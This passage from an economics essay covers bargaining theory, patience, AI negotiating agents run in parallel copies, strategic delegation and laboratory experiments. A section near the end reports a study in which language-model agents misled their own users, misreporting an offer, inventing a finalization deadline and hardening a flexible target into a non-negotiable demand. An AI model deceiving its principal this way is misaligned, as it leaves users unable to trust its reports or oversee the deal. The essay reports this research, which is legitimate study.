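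If the seller instead announces a price to both buyers, and both can reply with competing offers, the price rises to about 100 because the keener buyer now has to match what the other would pay. If the keener buyer valued the good at 250, the price would be about 125 under either procedure, because the seller could get more by bargaining than the 100 the other buyer would pay.

The same reasoning applies to a buyer with several sellers. A person who calls sellers in turn may gain little from a long list, while copies of an AI agent that hear all the answers at once can make the sellers compete. *Alternating-offers bargaining in one-to-many and many-to-many settings* (An, Gatti and Lesser, 2016) analyses a buyer who makes offers to every seller simultaneously. It finds that an agent has more bargaining power when it has more trading partners and fewer competitors.

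To get this benefit, the copies have to share what they learn. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) makes a similar point about a seller with many goods and one buyer. The seller can charge more by negotiating over all the goods together than by negotiating over each one independently.

### What another quote is worth

Parallel talks also help when sellers name a price and refuse to haggle. Suppose n sellers give independent quotes, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The quotes divide this range into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the lowest quote averages $100/(n + 1). That is $50 with one seller, $10 with nine and $1 with 99.

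The gain from each extra quote shrinks quickly. The second lowers the expected price by about $17, the tenth by 91 cents and the hundredth by one cent. If each quote costs a person $4 worth of time, they should ask for four quotes, and the lowest will average $20. An agent that spends 10 cents per quote should ask for 31, and the lowest will average about $3.

If the sellers haggle, the range might describe their private minimum prices. The seller with the lowest minimum then only has to undercut the second-lowest, so with nine sellers the price averages about $20 instead of $10.

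Copies are most valuable to a buyer in a hurry, because a buyer with plenty of time could collect the same quotes one by one and stop as soon as a good one arrived. In *Parallelism or Concession*, Xu and Zhu (2026) study a firm that has promised a customer a product and has time for only one round of talks with suppliers. They note that if the firm could retry failed talks immediately at almost no cost, negotiating with one supplier after another would do at least as well as negotiating with several at once.

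In one of their examples, scaled so that the suppliers' minimum prices average $100, a firm has an order worth $140 and can approach 20 suppliers. Failing to fill the order costs $20, each conversation costs $1, and each supplier acceptance beyond the first costs $5. With a single negotiator, the firm should be willing to pay about $100, which gives it a 50 percent chance of success and an expected profit of $9. If it can copy its negotiator, it should use 14 copies and let none of them pay more than $58. Each copy then has only a 15 percent chance of success, but at least one succeeds in 90 percent of orders, and the expected profit rises to $52.

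Xu and Zhu proved that, under certain assumptions about suppliers' prices, a firm with more copies should never set a higher price limit than a firm with fewer. Each copy can be tougher because the firm no longer depends on any one conversation.

### Quotes that move together

All these gains shrink if the sellers' prices are not independent. If every seller uses the same pricing model and gives the same quote, the lowest of 99 quotes still averages $50. In a milder case, each quote is the average of a number common to all sellers and a number specific to that seller, both spread evenly from $0 to $100. The lowest quote then averages $30 with nine sellers and $25.50 with 99, so the 90 extra quotes save an average of $4.50.

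In Xu and Zhu's example, strong correlation between suppliers reduces expected profit from $52 to $4 if the firm plans as though they were independent. A firm that knew about the correlation would use only four copies, let them pay more and expect a profit of $17.

Sellers that share a model may also compete less. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which a language model chose every trader's bids, and sellers took a growing share of the surplus from buyers. When a simple learning algorithm chose the bids, the sellers' gains levelled off. The buyers used the language model too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the sellers' gains came from sharing a model with each other.

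### Coordinating the copies

A buyer who wants one piano and has forty copies of an agent negotiate for it could end up buying more than one. A low price limit doesn't remove this risk. In Xu and Zhu's example with 14 copies, two or more suppliers accept in 65 percent of orders. Walmart's automated talks with suppliers, by contrast, can end in thousands of separate contracts, so copies there increase both the number of deals and any reputation for stubbornness.

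Researchers were studying one-to-many negotiation, in which one agent bargains with several opponents, long before language models could negotiate. *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) reviews 22 papers on it. In a common design, the agent runs a separate negotiation thread for each opponent, and a coordinator sets the threads' targets.

Nguyen and Jennings (2004), in *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, built a buyer of this kind. When one thread reaches a provisional deal, the coordinator has the other threads accept nothing worse, so the deal becomes an outside option in each of them. Either side can drop a provisional deal by paying a fee that rises as the deadline approaches. In an earlier version, provisional deals bound the sellers but not the buyer, an arrangement Nguyen and Jennings later considered unrealistic.

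In the simulations, raising the fee from 5 percent of the deal's value to 100 percent cut the buyer's average result from 0.63 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, against sellers who never backed out. Much of the buyer's advantage therefore came from being able to leave one seller for another for a small fee. A buyer that accepted only clearly good provisional deals also got better final deals than one that took any improvement, and completed at least as many.

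An and colleagues prevent duplicate purchases by adding a confirmation step. A seller's acceptance doesn't bind anyone until the buyer confirms it, so if five sellers accept, the buyer can confirm one and end the other talks. Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, trained a buyer that can also ask a seller to reserve an offer.

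In *Negotiating Concurrently with Unknown Opponents in Complex, Real-Time Domains*, Williams, Robu and colleagues (2012) combined a confirmation step with a fee for backing out. An infinite fee reduced average results by no more than 0.04, far less than in Nguyen and Jennings's simulations. The confirmation step may explain much of the difference, because it lets the buyer compare acceptances before committing to one.

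In the simpler version of their strategy, the coordinator gives every thread the same target u, the value of a deal to the agent. It chooses the u that maximizes

u × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)],

where pᵢ is the chance that opponent i would agree to a deal worth u to the agent. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one opponent agrees.

Suppose the buyer values a piano at $100 and each seller's minimum price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. With one seller, the agent should offer $50, which succeeds half the time, for an expected gain of $25. With nine sellers, it should offer each about $23. At least one accepts 90 percent of the time, and the expected gain is about $70.

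Williams and colleagues also tried a separate target for each opponent, but found no significant improvement with up to seven opponents. The more complex calculation took longer, which left less time for making offers. Both versions assume that the opponents' responses are independent, but Williams and colleagues warn that the responses of similar opponents tend to be correlated.

This research provides little evidence on whether patience helps a buyer with many copies. Florijn and colleagues found that only a quarter of the papers they reviewed included any loss from delay.

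### What forty conversations cost the sellers

Suppose a buyer's agent talks to forty sellers and buys from one, and each conversation takes $2 worth of a seller's time. Together, the sellers spend $80 worth of time on a sale with a surplus of $100. Each seller has an average chance of 1 in 40 of making the sale, so answering such agents loses money on average unless the winning seller gets at least $80 of the surplus. Sellers could respond by ignoring these agents, asking for a deposit or refusing to haggle, which would leave the agents with fewer real alternatives.

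A buyer that pays only for its own computing has little reason to prevent this, since most of the harm falls on other people. Xu and Zhu recommend limiting how often agents may contact sellers and counting the sellers' attention as part of the cost of each conversation. In a similar example, they show that raising this cost from 10 cents to $6 reduces the best number of copies from 20 to 4.

### When both sides use copies

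Sellers can copy their agents too. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller whose language model bargains with many buyers at once. Its capacity to communicate is limited, so it must balance looking for the buyer who would pay most against bargaining harder with one buyer.

If every buyer can talk to every seller, extra conversations no longer favour one side. Copying agents doesn't create more pianos or more people who want one, so the outcome depends on the number of pianos and the number of buyers. Suppose there are 101 buyers and 100 sellers with one piano each, and every possible sale has the same surplus. Binmore and colleagues' survey describes a model by Binmore and Herrero in which nobody joins the market later. In that model, as finding a partner becomes almost effortless, the sellers get nearly the whole surplus, because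 one buyer will end up without a piano and each buyer would pay almost as much as a piano is worth to them to avoid being the one left out.

The imbalance matters much less if new traders keep arriving. In a model by Rubinstein and Wolinsky, where newcomers replace those who trade, the sellers' share equals the proportion of traders who are buyers. With 101 buyers and 100 sellers, this is just over 50 percent. So when search is easy, a small shortage is decisive in a one-off market but not in one with a steady flow of traders.

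### Copies that sell the same work

Copying can weaken an agent that sells its labour. Suppose a firm would pay up to $100 for a translation that costs $1 of computing to produce. A single provider that is as patient as the firm would get about half the surplus. If two rival providers run copies of the same model, the firm can ask both for offers, and the price falls to about $1. Patience doesn't help a provider that holds out for $50, because the firm can buy the same translation from its rival.

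The result depends on who controls the copies. A company that runs all of them has no reason to undercut itself and can bargain as one seller. Copies that pursued a shared goal of their own could also refuse to undercut each other, but they would still have to compete with any other developer's model that could do the same work. The result also depends on spare capacity. If there is only enough computing power for 100 translations and 101 firms want one, the price could rise towards $100, and much of the gain might go to whoever owns the chips.

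## Two agents that lose almost nothing by waiting

Suppose the piano seller also uses an AI agent, so that neither side gets tired or impatient. If both agents discount the future at all, the ratio of their discount rates still determines how they split the surplus. A buyer's agent with a rate of 0.01 percent a year gets $91 of a $100 surplus from a seller's agent with a rate of 0.1 percent, just as it would if the rates were 1 and 10 percent. At the lower rates, a year's delay would cost each side less than a cent, so the predicted split depends on a difference in rates that neither side could observe.

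### At exactly zero

If neither agent discounts, the model no longer predicts a single split. As before, let x be the buyer's agent's share when it makes the offer, and y its share when the seller's agent does. Without discounting, the two indifference conditions become 100 − x = 100 − y and y = x. Both hold whenever x and y are equal, so both shares could be 3, 50 or 97. Binmore and colleagues show in their survey that each solution to these conditions gives a different equilibrium.

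For example, suppose both agents expect the buyer's side to get 80. The buyer's agent refuses anything less, because it loses nothing by waiting a round to get 80. The seller's agent gains nothing by holding out for more than 20, because its refusals don't change what the buyer's agent expects. The same reasoning would support a split that gives the buyer's side 20 and the seller's side 80.

Endless disagreement can also be an equilibrium. Suppose each agent always demands the whole surplus of 100, and both treat any smaller demand as a sign that the agent making it will soon give up everything. An agent that offered 40 would be refused and end up with nothing, so neither has a reason to offer anything. Slight impatience rules this out, because an agent that expected 100 in the next round would accept a little less today. That leaves something for the other agent, and Shaked and Sutton's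 argument then narrows the possible outcomes to one. The survey cites the economist John Cross's 1969 remark that if the date of an agreement didn't matter, reaching one wouldn't matter either.

The prediction can also fail when discount rates are slightly above zero, because a round's delay then costs less than a cent, the smallest unit of price. Delay costs this little when, for example, two agents bargain over $100, exchange one offer a day and discount at 1 percent a year.

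### Breakdown, deadlines and conventions

A small risk of breakdown can affect the split more than tiny discount rates do. If two risk-neutral agents have discount rates of 0.01 and 0.1 percent and would get nothing if the talks collapsed, a 1 percent chance of collapse per year is enough to bring them close to an even split. Rasmusen's intuition is that the agent with the bigger share would lose more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

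Deadlines can have a more extreme effect. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) studied automated agents that have firm, private deadlines and can make offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent facing it concedes the whole surplus. If the buyer's agent has until Tuesday and the seller's agent has until Friday, they make no deal until Tuesday, when the seller's agent gets everything. Neither agent gains by proposing a compromise earlier, because the offer would suggest that the proposer's deadline is early, and the recipient would do better to wait. If the recipient did accept, the offer must have been too generous.

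In most cases in this model, an agent's discount factor and attitude to risk don't affect what it gets. This holds only if the deadlines are firm. An owner who would rather extend a deadline than give away the whole surplus could tell the agent to keep negotiating after it passes.

Larson and Sandholm (2002), in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, found that agents also wait when they have to compute what a deal is worth. In their example, two delivery companies could save mileage by pooling their parcels, but good routes are hard to compute. At each step, an agent can work on its own routes, the other company's routes or the joint routes, and it cannot see what the other agent has computed. In equilibrium, both agents keep computing and make no offers until the first deadline, when one makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, even though the rules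 allow many rounds of offers.

Without deadlines or a risk of breakdown, a convention might determine the split. If both agents expect equal division and lose nothing by waiting, each will refuse if the other demands 60%, so both have reason to keep expecting equal division. Two agents built on the same language model may well share this expectation.

Persistent demands could weaken the convention, however. Binmore and colleagues point out that if expectations ignore past behaviour, a party must keep expecting an offer of 50 from someone who has always demanded 60, which they find hard to justify. An agent that learned from experience might start to expect only 40, and its opponent would then have changed the convention just by repeating a demand.

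### The cost of computing a round

Even an agent that doesn't mind delay uses some computing power in each round. This may cost a fraction of a cent when the agents are only negotiating a price, but *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains* notes that finding suitable offers in a complex negotiation can take significant resources. The cost is a fixed amount per round, and in Rubinstein's fixed-cost version of the game, the side with the lower cost gets almost everything.

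Suppose each round costs the buyer's agent 1 cent and the seller's agent 2 cents, and neither discounts future gains. Suppose also, as a first guess, that the buyer's agent keeps $50 of the $100 surplus when it makes the offer. When the seller's agent makes the offer, it then has to leave the buyer's agent $49.99, which is $50 minus the cost of another round, and it keeps $50.01. If the seller's agent refuses an offer, it can therefore expect $50.01 minus 2 cents, or $49.99. The buyer's agent needs to offer only that much, so it can keep $50.01 rather than $50. Repeating the calculation from $50.01 gives $50.02, and after 5,000 calculations in all, the buyer's agent keeps the whole $100.

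If the seller switched to an agent that cost 0.9 cents a round, the seller's side would get almost everything instead. If both agents cost the same, the calculation never moves from the original guess, so a wide range of splits can be equilibria. According to Binmore and colleagues, some of these equilibria involve refused offers when the common cost is at most a third of the surplus. The resulting delays need not disappear as the time between offers shrinks. Binmore and colleagues therefore question whether fully informed, rational parties always avoid waste when bargaining costs are negligible.

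The all-or-nothing result holds only when both agents are extremely patient. If each round of delay also reduced both sides' gains by 1 percent, the cheaper agent would get $50.76 when it made the first offer, and only about 50 cents of that would come from its lower computing cost. With a cost advantage of one cent, it gets the whole surplus only when delay reduces the gains by less than about 0.01 percent a round. Agents that discount at 1 percent a year and exchange offers daily are well below this threshold.

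Another problem is that the seller's agent has no reason to spend 2 cents to start talks that will leave it with nothing. If it stays away, the buyer's agent gets nothing either, so the buyer might have to promise the seller a share in advance.

### Long standoffs

Abreu and Gul's model of obstinate types suggests that a standoff between patient agents can do considerable harm, even though each loses little by waiting another day. If both agents demand 60 out of 100, have the same small chance of being obstinate, and discount at 1 percent a day, each has to concede at a rate of 2 percent a day to keep the other willing to wait. The standoff then lasts about 25 days on average.

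If both discount rates fall to 0.1 percent a day, each agent loses a tenth as much by waiting as before. Each will then keep waiting even if the other concedes at a tenth of the former rate, so the standoff lasts about 250 days. If the agents discounted at 1 percent a year, it would last about 25 years.

The waste is the same in all three cases. A flexible agent is willing to concede at the start and take 40, so it cannot expect more than 40 from waiting. The two sides together expect 80, so the delay uses up a fifth of the surplus. The waste grows as the demands overlap more. It would be a tenth of the surplus if both agents demanded 55, and three fifths if both demanded 80.

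The programs' owners would lose interest and end the talks over the piano long before 25 years had passed, but a breakdown is also wasteful. Suppose two risk-neutral agents don't discount at all, but the talks may collapse at any time and leave both with nothing. By the same reasoning as before, each agent concedes at twice the rate at which talks collapse. One negotiation in five therefore collapses before either agent concedes, however small the daily risk.

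Abreu and Gul found that this waste disappears if obstinate types are extremely rare and make many different demands, because a more modest demand then tends to win. Suppose one agent demands 50 and the other 60, and they are equally patient. If each has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, Abreu and Gul's formula implies a 60 percent chance that the agent demanding 60 gives in at once. If the chance of obstinacy is one in a million, this rises to 94 percent. Both sides then have good reason to ask for about half. But it would be hard for either side to be that sure the other's program is flexible without being able to read its instructions.

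Greater patience does not lengthen delay in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, where the parties' payoffs during a disagreement depend on how they act in the meantime, as when a firm and its supplier keep trading under an expired contract. If the parties are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including some with delay, even when both are fully informed. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs available during the disagreement.

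### Terms that last for years

Unlike a one-time price, the terms of a supply contract may apply for years, so good terms are worth more to a patient agent. Fearon (1998) made this argument about states in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Earlier theorists had emphasized that a long "shadow of the future" helps states cooperate, because states that care about later payoffs have more to lose from retaliation if they cheat. Fearon agreed, but added that it also gives states a reason to bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time.

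In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. Each state prefers a different deal, and each holds out until one of them concedes. They then have to enforce the agreement themselves, by ending cooperation if either cheats. If both deals are enforceable and the states don't settle immediately, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the first state's yearly payoffs from its preferred deal and the other deal, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without a deal, and r is their discount rate. The second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

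In Fearon's example, each state gets 1 a year from its preferred deal and nothing from the other deal, and loses 5 a year while there is no deal. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the average delay in the least efficient equilibrium is one year, and the states agree within a year 63 percent of the time. With a rate of 1 percent, the average delay is ten years, and they agree within a year less than 10 percent of the time. More patient states again take longer to agree, but in both cases the delay wastes about 9 percent of the gain from cooperating.

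Fearon also considered states that don't know how much the other loses without a deal. A state that loses little holds out longer, which shows that its position is strong. If waiting does little harm, it has to hold out longer to be convincing. Shorter agreements should be easier to reach, because each side has less time to benefit from better terms. Two firms' agents might therefore agree on a one-year contract sooner than on a ten-year one.

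The restriction to two deals matters greatly. Fearon acknowledges that fully informed parties who can propose any compromise typically agree at once, whatever their discount rates. When the parties have private information, some models predict immediate agreement as the loss from waiting approaches zero, while others predict longer and longer delays. An obvious compromise could also speed up agreement.

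The historical evidence that Fearon cites is inconclusive. Studies of arms, trade and financial negotiations often find that states failed to agree on terms, and less often that they feared cheating. This fits the model, but it may also be because states tend to negotiate seriously only when they expect they can enforce the result. The studies also don't show that more patient states took longer to agree.

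*Rewarding Impatience* (Blaydes 2004) uses a simpler version of Fearon's model to show that impatience can be an advantage when an agreement is self-enforcing. An impatient partner is more tempted to cheat, so it may need a larger share to stay in the agreement. Suppose two partners divide 100 a year, and either could cheat for a one-time gain of 300, ending the arrangement. A partner with a discount rate of 5 percent values a permanent income at 20 times its yearly amount, so 15 a year is enough to keep it from cheating. A partner with a discount rate of 15 percent needs 45. If they divided the money by the ratio of their discount rates, the impatient partner would get only 25.

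Blaydes applied the model to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and reported that OPEC allowed poor, populous and unstable members to overproduce. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on ‘Rewarding Impatience’*, found computer-related errors in the statistics. Blaydes (2006) replied in *‘Rewarding Impatience’ Revisited* that the criticism concerned the statistical tests. It therefore leaves the theoretical argument intact but makes the evidence from OPEC less certain.

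Two very patient partners would have little temptation to cheat. If both discounted at 0.1 percent a year in the example above, any division that gave each at least 0.3 out of 100 would keep both from cheating, so they would still have nearly the whole 100 to bargain over.

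## Whose costs count when an agent bargains for someone

An AI agent may lose almost nothing by waiting, but the person it works for usually loses something. Suppose a tenant has to leave their old flat on Friday, and on Monday their agent starts negotiating the rent for a new one. The agent could haggle for months, but the tenant has movers to book and may end up paying for a hotel.

The tenant's real losses determine their economic patience, but the agent acts on its strategic patience. Liang and Xu separate the two because agents finish a round of bargaining in seconds, while the principal's losses build up over days. How long a deal actually takes depends largely on human review and approval.

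Confusing the loss per day with the loss per round can be expensive. Suppose each day without a flat reduces the tenant's gain from a deal by 20 percent, but the tenant tells the agent that the gain falls by 20 percent per round. If a round lasts a second, the agent will treat a deal in the tenth round as worth 13 percent of one in the first, although the tenant has lost practically nothing in those nine seconds. A landlord's agent that measured delay in real time could then take nearly the whole surplus.

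Few principals are likely to write a discount factor into a prompt. According to Liang and Xu, commercial systems such as Pactum and Arkestro instead give their agents contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules. An agent's strategic patience then depends on details such as how many refusals trigger a fallback.

### A patient agent for a hurried tenant

Suppose the surplus on the lease is $1,000. The agents exchange one offer a day because the tenant and landlord both want to approve each offer. Each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 20 percent for the tenant and 5 percent for the landlord. If the tenant's agent makes the first offer and acts on the tenant's real losses, the tenant gets $208 in Rubinstein's model. Faster rounds alone would not help the tenant, because the ratio of the two discount rates would stay the same. With offers every second and both agents acting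 on real losses, the tenant would get $187.

Suppose the tenant tells the agent to act as though a day's delay cost only 5 percent. If the landlord believes that figure and gives in, the agent gets $513 on Monday. Nobody has to wait, so the tenant's real impatience doesn't affect the result.

But the landlord may have heard that the tenant must be out by Friday, and offer only $167, which a hurried tenant would accept. The agent refuses because, under its instructions, $513 a day later is worth $487. If the landlord agrees to $513 on Friday, it is worth only $210 to the tenant, about what the agent could have got on Monday by acting on the tenant's real losses from delay. Any later agreement is worse. If the landlord would either agree to $513 at once or rent the flat to someone else, following the instructions benefits the tenant on average only when the chance of agreement is above 41 percent.

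A tenant therefore can't choose the setting just by deciding how patient to appear. In Liang and Xu's tests, the most profitable setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

### Choosing a delegate unlike yourself

Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing a representative whose preferences differ from one's own to influence how the other side responds. A principal can use it to hide a fear of breakdown as well as a dislike of delay. The piano seller with square-root utility, who gets a third of the surplus under Nash's solution, would get half by sending a risk-neutral delegate.

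*Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) describes a 1979 result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian. They assumed that Nash's solution divides the surplus according to the preferences each party reports, truthfully or not. Each party then does best to report that it is risk-neutral, whatever the other reports. Sending a delegate has the same effect as a false report, because the solution uses the delegate's preferences in place of the principal's.

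Dallas Burtraw showed in 1992 that several equilibria are possible if the parties can choose from a wider range of preferences. His 1993 paper, *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, studies principals who communicate their instructions imperfectly. Their agents sometimes fail to agree, and the dispute then goes to a procedure such as arbitration. Risk aversion still affects the result, but less than it does in Nash's solution. Prompts are also an imperfect way to give instructions, so a principal who asks for a tough agent may get a tougher one than they wanted.

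### What the other side can see

The landlord in the example yields because of the agent's instructions, so the landlord has to know them. If they are private, the landlord can base offers only on what tenants in that position would be expected to write, rather than on what this tenant actually wrote. If the landlord expects an agent that will accept $167 and does not change the offer, a secretly patient agent will refuse it and the tenant will lose the flat. The tenant would do better to let the agent accept.

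Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can work as a commitment when the other side cannot observe it. It cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of motivating an agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Hidden contracts can matter when these conditions fail.

Visible contracts are so much more powerful that the theory can no longer be used to predict who will gain. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) let both principals sign contracts with their agents that everyone can see. They proved that suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The tenant and landlord could use such contracts to secure an even split, or one that gives either side nearly everything.

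The landlord must also believe that the mandate will last. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) models a seller's intermediary who can interrupt the talks to renegotiate the intermediary's contract with the seller. This weakens the commitment but does not destroy it, because renegotiating takes time. In the model, the seller always gains from delegation if the players are patient enough, but the gains are smaller in markets where it is easier to search for another partner.

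This is little help to a tenant who can edit a prompt in seconds, but it is more useful to a company that is slow to change its agents' limits.

### When both principals do it

If both sides choose their delegates strategically, they can both end up worse off. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studied two parties who each pick a negotiator before the talks. In a leading case, each party sends someone whose tastes differ from its own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. Segendorff reports that in Jones's model, where the negotiators divide two goods, delegation never leaves both parties better off than if they had represented themselves.

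For example, suppose Anna and Ben inherit 60 crates of wine and 60 boxes of books. Anna's utility from w crates and b boxes is w^0.8 × b^0.2, so she cares mostly about wine. Ben's is w^0.2 × b^0.8. If they bargain for themselves and Nash's solution determines the outcome, Anna gets 48 crates and 12 boxes, and Ben gets 12 crates and 48 boxes.

Anna can do better by sending a delegate who cares less about wine than she does. Such a delegate needs more crates of wine in return for each box of books, and the best one for Anna gets her 45 crates and 20 boxes. This raises her utility by 5 percent and lowers Ben's by 10 percent. But Ben has the same incentive. In equilibrium, they both send delegates with more moderate tastes than their own, and Anna ends up with 40 crates and 20 boxes, while Ben gets the reverse. Compared with what they would have if both had stayed honest, each has exchanged eight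 items they wanted for eight they cared less about and is about 4 percent worse off. Neither would gain by being the only one to go back to honesty.

Patience can do more damage, because delay destroys part of the surplus. Suppose the tenant and the landlord both tell their agents to hold out for more than half, and the owners lose patience on Friday and split the $1,000 evenly. After four days' delay, the tenant's $500 is worth $205 and the landlord's is worth $407. If both agents had acted on their owners' real losses from delay, the tenant would have had $208 on Monday and the landlord $792.

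In Segendorff's own model, the outcome also depends on who decides what happens if talks fail. Two nations bargain over how much each will contribute to a shared good, such as a cleaner atmosphere. If each principal keeps the right to set its nation's contribution when talks fail, delegation leaves both principals better off than without negotiating, but at least one does worse than if both had bargained themselves.

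If the agents instead decide what to do after a breakdown, each principal wants an agent who cares less about the shared good. Such an agent would contribute little after a breakdown, so the other side would concede more to avoid one. When both principals choose such agents, the deal can leave both worse off than if they had not negotiated. An owner might therefore let an agent negotiate but keep the decision about what to do if the talks fail.

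### Agents that depart from their mandate

All of this assumes that the agent does what its mandate implies. Human agents often have reasons not to. If an estate agent on a 2 percent commission could get a client another $500 by giving up a weekend, the client would gain $490 and the estate agent $10, so the estate agent may prefer to close the deal on Friday. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cont, 2001) studies how a seller should design a contract given such incentives.

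An AI provider's fees could speed up or slow down bargaining. A provider paid per completed deal would have a motive to build an agent that settles early, while one paid per message would have a motive to build one that keeps talking. Even without such a motive, a fee per message adds a fixed cost to every round. A tenant whose agent charged $2 an offer would have a real reason to hurry, unrelated to Friday.

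Language models may also be eager to agree regardless of fees. Liang and Xu cite work by Kirshner and colleagues that found them more oriented towards agreement than people are. But an eager agent won't necessarily reach a deal quickly. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models a principal who doesn't know how costly an agreement would be and delegates to an agent who does, but who is either more or less eager to agree than the principal. Some equilibria involve wasteful delay and others immediate agreement. Bargaining is very efficient when people meet face to face in the laboratory but often breaks down in the real world, which *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, 2000) attributes to the use of agents.

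### What people put into their prompts

A principal can also put their own traits into the mandate without meaning to. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for AI agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

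The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. Everyone had the same goal, because each person's bonus was the average surplus their two agents obtained, divided by 1,000. An even split was worth $2. If prompts conveyed this goal neutrally, the results should have varied only because language models give somewhat different answers each time.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that results were at least as widely spread when agents negotiated a sale as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. The participants' measured characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation in the agents' outcomes, and numerical representations of the text of their prompts explained 63 percent. The agents had no information about their principals' gender or personality, yet both helped to predict how well the agents did. Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas on the experiment,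 noted that the gender gap between agents was the reverse of the gap between people. Changing the model made little difference, unlike in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings.

The agents were following their prompts, so it is not surprising that the prompts predict what they did. The 17 percent is more interesting because it links the results to people who were no longer involved. But the bonus depended on the price, not on how long the talks took, so the experiment leaves open whether impatient people write prompts that make their agents impatient. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition in which agents with more domineering prompts got more out of the deals they made, so a principal's temperament could plausibly affect the price through the tone of the instructions.

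### A user who stays involved

Many principals will want to monitor the talks, which can also change how an agent acts. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games, in which each of eight language models bargained against a copy of itself. In half of the negotiations, both agents' prompts included their users' preferences. In the rest, one agent had to consult a user, played by another language model, who gave guidance at the start, answered questions during the talks and had to approve the deal.

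The side with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain was 36 percent in a simple price negotiation but not significant in two games where the parties had to find trades that suited both. Agents with a user conceded in smaller steps. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 percent of negotiations, compared with 3 percent for agents without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. Presenting flexible preferences as fixed had almost no correlation with better results, although it looks like one of Schelling's commitment tactics.

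Agents also misled their own users in 14.3 percent of negotiations, usually by misreporting the state of the talks. The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would finalize the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A tenant who has to move on Friday would find a false deadline like this easy to believe.

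Pan and colleagues then tried a passive user who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misled the user in 8.6 percent of negotiations. A user who gave real guidance only at the start got about half the extra earnings. The extra earnings therefore seem to come from what users tell their agents, but much of the misconduct still occurs when the agent reports to a user who gives no guidance. The users were simulated, and Pan and colleagues could not explain why the agents' behaviour changed.

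Agents with a user also made more offers, an average of 5.0 compared with 2.9 for agents without one. Payouts in these games depended only on the terms of the deal, so delay did not reduce them, but a real user may take hours to answer each question. If consulting the tenant delayed the lease by one day, a 13.7 percent gain would become a 9 percent loss.

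## Laboratory experiments with human bargainers

In Rubinstein's model, a modest difference in patience can give the more patient side almost everything. In laboratory experiments, the more patient person usually gets only a little more than half, and in one experiment patience even reduced people's shares. Results are much closer to the theory's predictions when each round of bargaining costs a fixed amount.

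### Waiting a week or a month

Kim and colleagues tested patience directly by making some people wait longer than others for their money. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain in pairs over $50 by making alternating offers. The talks took minutes, but each refusal postponed payment by a week for some players and by a month for others. Each refusal also carried a 25 percent chance of ending the game with nothing for either player. The experimenters assigned the delays at random, so the two groups did not otherwise differ systematically, and told both players about them. Each student played ten games against changing opponents, and one game chosen at random determined the payment.

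When weekly players met monthly ones, the weekly players opened by demanding 54.1 percent on average and the monthly players 52.1 percent. The gap grew with experience and averaged 3.2 percent of the sum, or $1.60, over the last five games. Weekly players had the same advantage in the offers that opponents accepted. But about half of all opening offers were even splits, and asking for more gained players little, if anything. Opponents accepted about 95 percent of even splits, so a weekly player who always proposed one would have earned at least $23.88 on average, compared with the $23.76 that weekly players actually earned.

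In another version, every payment started a week later, so even an immediate agreement brought no money that day. Weekly and monthly players now both demanded 53.2 percent on average. The weekly players may have kept some advantage, because among players who demanded more than half, they still asked for more. Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. Players were no longer tempted by immediate cash to accept a low offer, which in theory lowers every opening demand and leaves less room for a difference between the groups. The extra week may also have made it harder to see who had the advantage.

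The remaining version tested for present bias. A refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player's payments also started a week late. The late start would make no difference if players had a constant discount rate, but would be an advantage if they had present bias, because only the opponent could get money today. Players with the late start demanded more, 53.3 percent compared with 51.9. They seem to have expected their opponents to give something up for immediate payment.

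Fairness could also explain this result. An even split gave one player $25 today and the other $25 next week, so the player who had to wait may have felt entitled to a little extra. Kim and colleagues doubt that fairness is the whole explanation. If most people felt this way, many players who could get their money at once would have offered more than half, but only about 9 percent did in the first five games and 4 percent in the last five.

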